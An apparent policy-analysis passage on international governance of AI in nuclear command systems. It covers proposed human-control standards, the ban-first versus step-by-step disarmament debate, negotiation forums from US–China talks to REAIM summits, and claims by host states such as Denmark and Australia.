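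Nikita Gryazin, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, suggests a minimum standard that could help define the word. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it. A system that failed any of these requirements would be a fair candidate for a ban. He expects the treaty to take a long time, and argues that confidence-building measures can proceed in parallel and establish practices the treaty can build on. He would begin with national fail-safe reviews and bilateral crisis procedures.

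The participants also endorsed two older treaties, the NPT and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose strongest supporters disagree about the order of disarmament. The United States and many of its allies favour a step-by-step approach, in which states would end nuclear testing, stop making material for weapons, reduce their arsenals and improve verification, with a complete ban coming near the end. Supporters of this order say countries will not give up nuclear weapons until they feel safe without them, and that a ban removes no weapons if no nuclear-armed state joins it.

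States that support prohibition first reply that the steps have stalled. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 is still not in force. Diplomats agreed in 1995 on a mandate for talks to stop the production of fissile material for weapons, but have never completed a treaty. In a strict sequence, one blocked step holds up all the later ones. These states would rather ban the weapons immediately, make it harder to defend having them, and settle the details of elimination afterwards.

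The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017, allows a nuclear-armed state to join before it has destroyed its weapons, provided that it takes them off operational status at once and follows a timetable for destroying them. An international authority that the parties would designate later would verify the destruction. The treaty therefore places removal from operational status before both verification and disarmament.

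No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for victims. Both concern tests that ended decades ago, so they are weak evidence that a ban can change present nuclear policy.

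The dispute over order matters less for AI than for arsenals. On the last day of the conference, the 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. They asked for this smaller limit before their own ban had succeeded. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that a forum of the ban's supporters had already heard similar concerns, especially that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. The parties also declared in the same document that it "is imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately, which answered the long-standing worry that such an appeal legitimises nuclear use by humans.

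India took a similar position. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to News India Times (2026), India also argued for step-by-step disarmament within a universal and non-discriminatory framework, and said that the prohibition treaty imposes no obligations on it.

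India's principle covers about as much as the 2024 US–China pledge, since it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. That may be why India could state it a year after abstaining on resolution 80/23, which asks for human control of command systems as a whole. However, India does not fit neatly into either camp. It has long asked for negotiations on a convention that would ban any use of nuclear weapons well before they are eliminated. It also said in October that it was ready to make its no-first-use policy a multilateral legal commitment.

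States on both sides can therefore accept a crude limit on AI now. They would disagree about a treaty like the one proposed in Rome, because its drafters would have to say whether it was an interim rule until nuclear weapons are abolished or a standard for keeping them responsibly. Resolution 80/23 was explicitly an interim rule, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

### Where to negotiate

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states involved | Result on AI in nuclear command |
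|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | 2 | A joint sentence on human control in 2024 |
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | No formal joint declaration |
| NPT review conference | 5 | No agreed document in 2026 |
| Summits on responsible military AI | 4 endorsed the 2024 text | A broad sentence on human control |
| Prohibition treaty | 0 | An appeal to others in December 2026 |

Bilateral talks have produced the only joint pledge by rivals. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers it unlikely that governments can rebuild the treaty-based approach of the superpower era, now that there are three nuclear "peers". But it suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear subjects or on AI elsewhere.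 Even so, a Chinese arms control official has no obvious American counterpart for AI. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while several agencies share it in Washington, as The Straits Times notes.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states already meet to discuss risk reduction. Su and colleagues think these states broadly accept human control as an implicit norm, though they have never jointly declared it at a high level. Gryazin wants them to draw up a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Talks in this forum would address Russia's objection that the Assembly took up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it, but would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

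The NPT review conference brings the five nuclear-weapon states together with nearly all the states that have no nuclear weapons, but it works by consensus. In May 2026 it ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Any provision on AI in a draft fails with the rest of the text, even if nobody objects to it. This is a good argument against bundling largely unrelated subjects. India and Pakistan's lists of nuclear facilities help their ban on attacking those facilities to work, but a paragraph on AI does nothing to settle a dispute about disarmament.

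Majority voting avoids deadlock but does not win the support of the states that matter most. Jiji Press (2026) reports that in October a General Assembly committee approved, by 150 votes to 7, a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. The resolution mentioned the failure in May. China and Russia opposed it, and the United States and France abstained.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN. In September 2024 delegates in Seoul adopted a non-binding blueprint that repeated the 2022 British, French and American wording on human control. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025). China attended but did not endorse it. Pakistan's support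 is striking because the wording on human control covers much more than the US–China sentence, and because Pakistan later abstained on resolution 80/23.

The summits then lost momentum. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the third summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese newspaper's report that 85 countries attended but only 35 signed the declaration, and that China and the United States did not sign. Summits like these can still help officials test wording, which is roughly the role that Su and colleagues give them, but they are poorly suited to binding governments, which can decline to sign.

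Diplomats working on autonomous weapons face the same choice. Bruun and colleagues describe more than a decade of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate an instrument there. States could move the work to the General Assembly, or outside the UN, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. Most have preferred to stay for now. The landmine treaty came quickly once its supporters left, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not join it.

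### A small group first

A small group of governments is more likely to agree on a text than a large one. If each government had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, two governments would both accept it 64 per cent of the time, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states 33 per cent of the time, and all nine nuclear-armed states 13 per cent of the time. In practice, governments do not decide independently, and an agreement between two may persuade a third. This is another reason to start small, as long as the others can join later on acceptable terms.

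The Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging but limited precedent for a US–China ban on automated launch. Three governments negotiated it in 1963 and opened it to everyone, and more than a hundred others soon signed. But France and China, which had the strongest reasons to test because they were still developing their weapons, refused. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A ban on automated launch could likewise fail to include the states with the strongest reasons to automate, which are smaller nuclear powers that fear losing their leaders in a first strike.

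Excluded states object to unequal terms as well as to being left out. India has never joined the NPT, which Washington and Moscow largely drafted, because it gives special status to states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Indian diplomats have this history in mind when they ask for a "non-discriminatory" framework. Their objection would be weak against a rule that nobody may automate a launch, which would bind every country equally, but much stronger against an agreement that let its founders keep certain kinds of software and denied them to latecomers. China raises a related concern when it argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

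States without nuclear weapons reply that they would suffer from a nuclear war they had no part in starting. Almost 150 of them attended the December conference as parties, signatories or observers. The harm they could suffer entitles them to be heard about the danger, and it may be enough to justify public declarations and reports to the UN. It less clearly entitles them to help design a crisis channel between two nuclear rivals, where each additional participant could slow or leak a message.

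Some countries have a more direct claim to a say, because they host parts of another country's NC3. The United States operates an early-warning radar in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and receives data from its warning satellites through a ground station in central Australia. If Washington and Beijing exchanged lists of warning sites that their AI agents must never enter, the American list would probably include places in both countries. Denmark and Australia would have good reason to ask for a say before Washington handed the list over.
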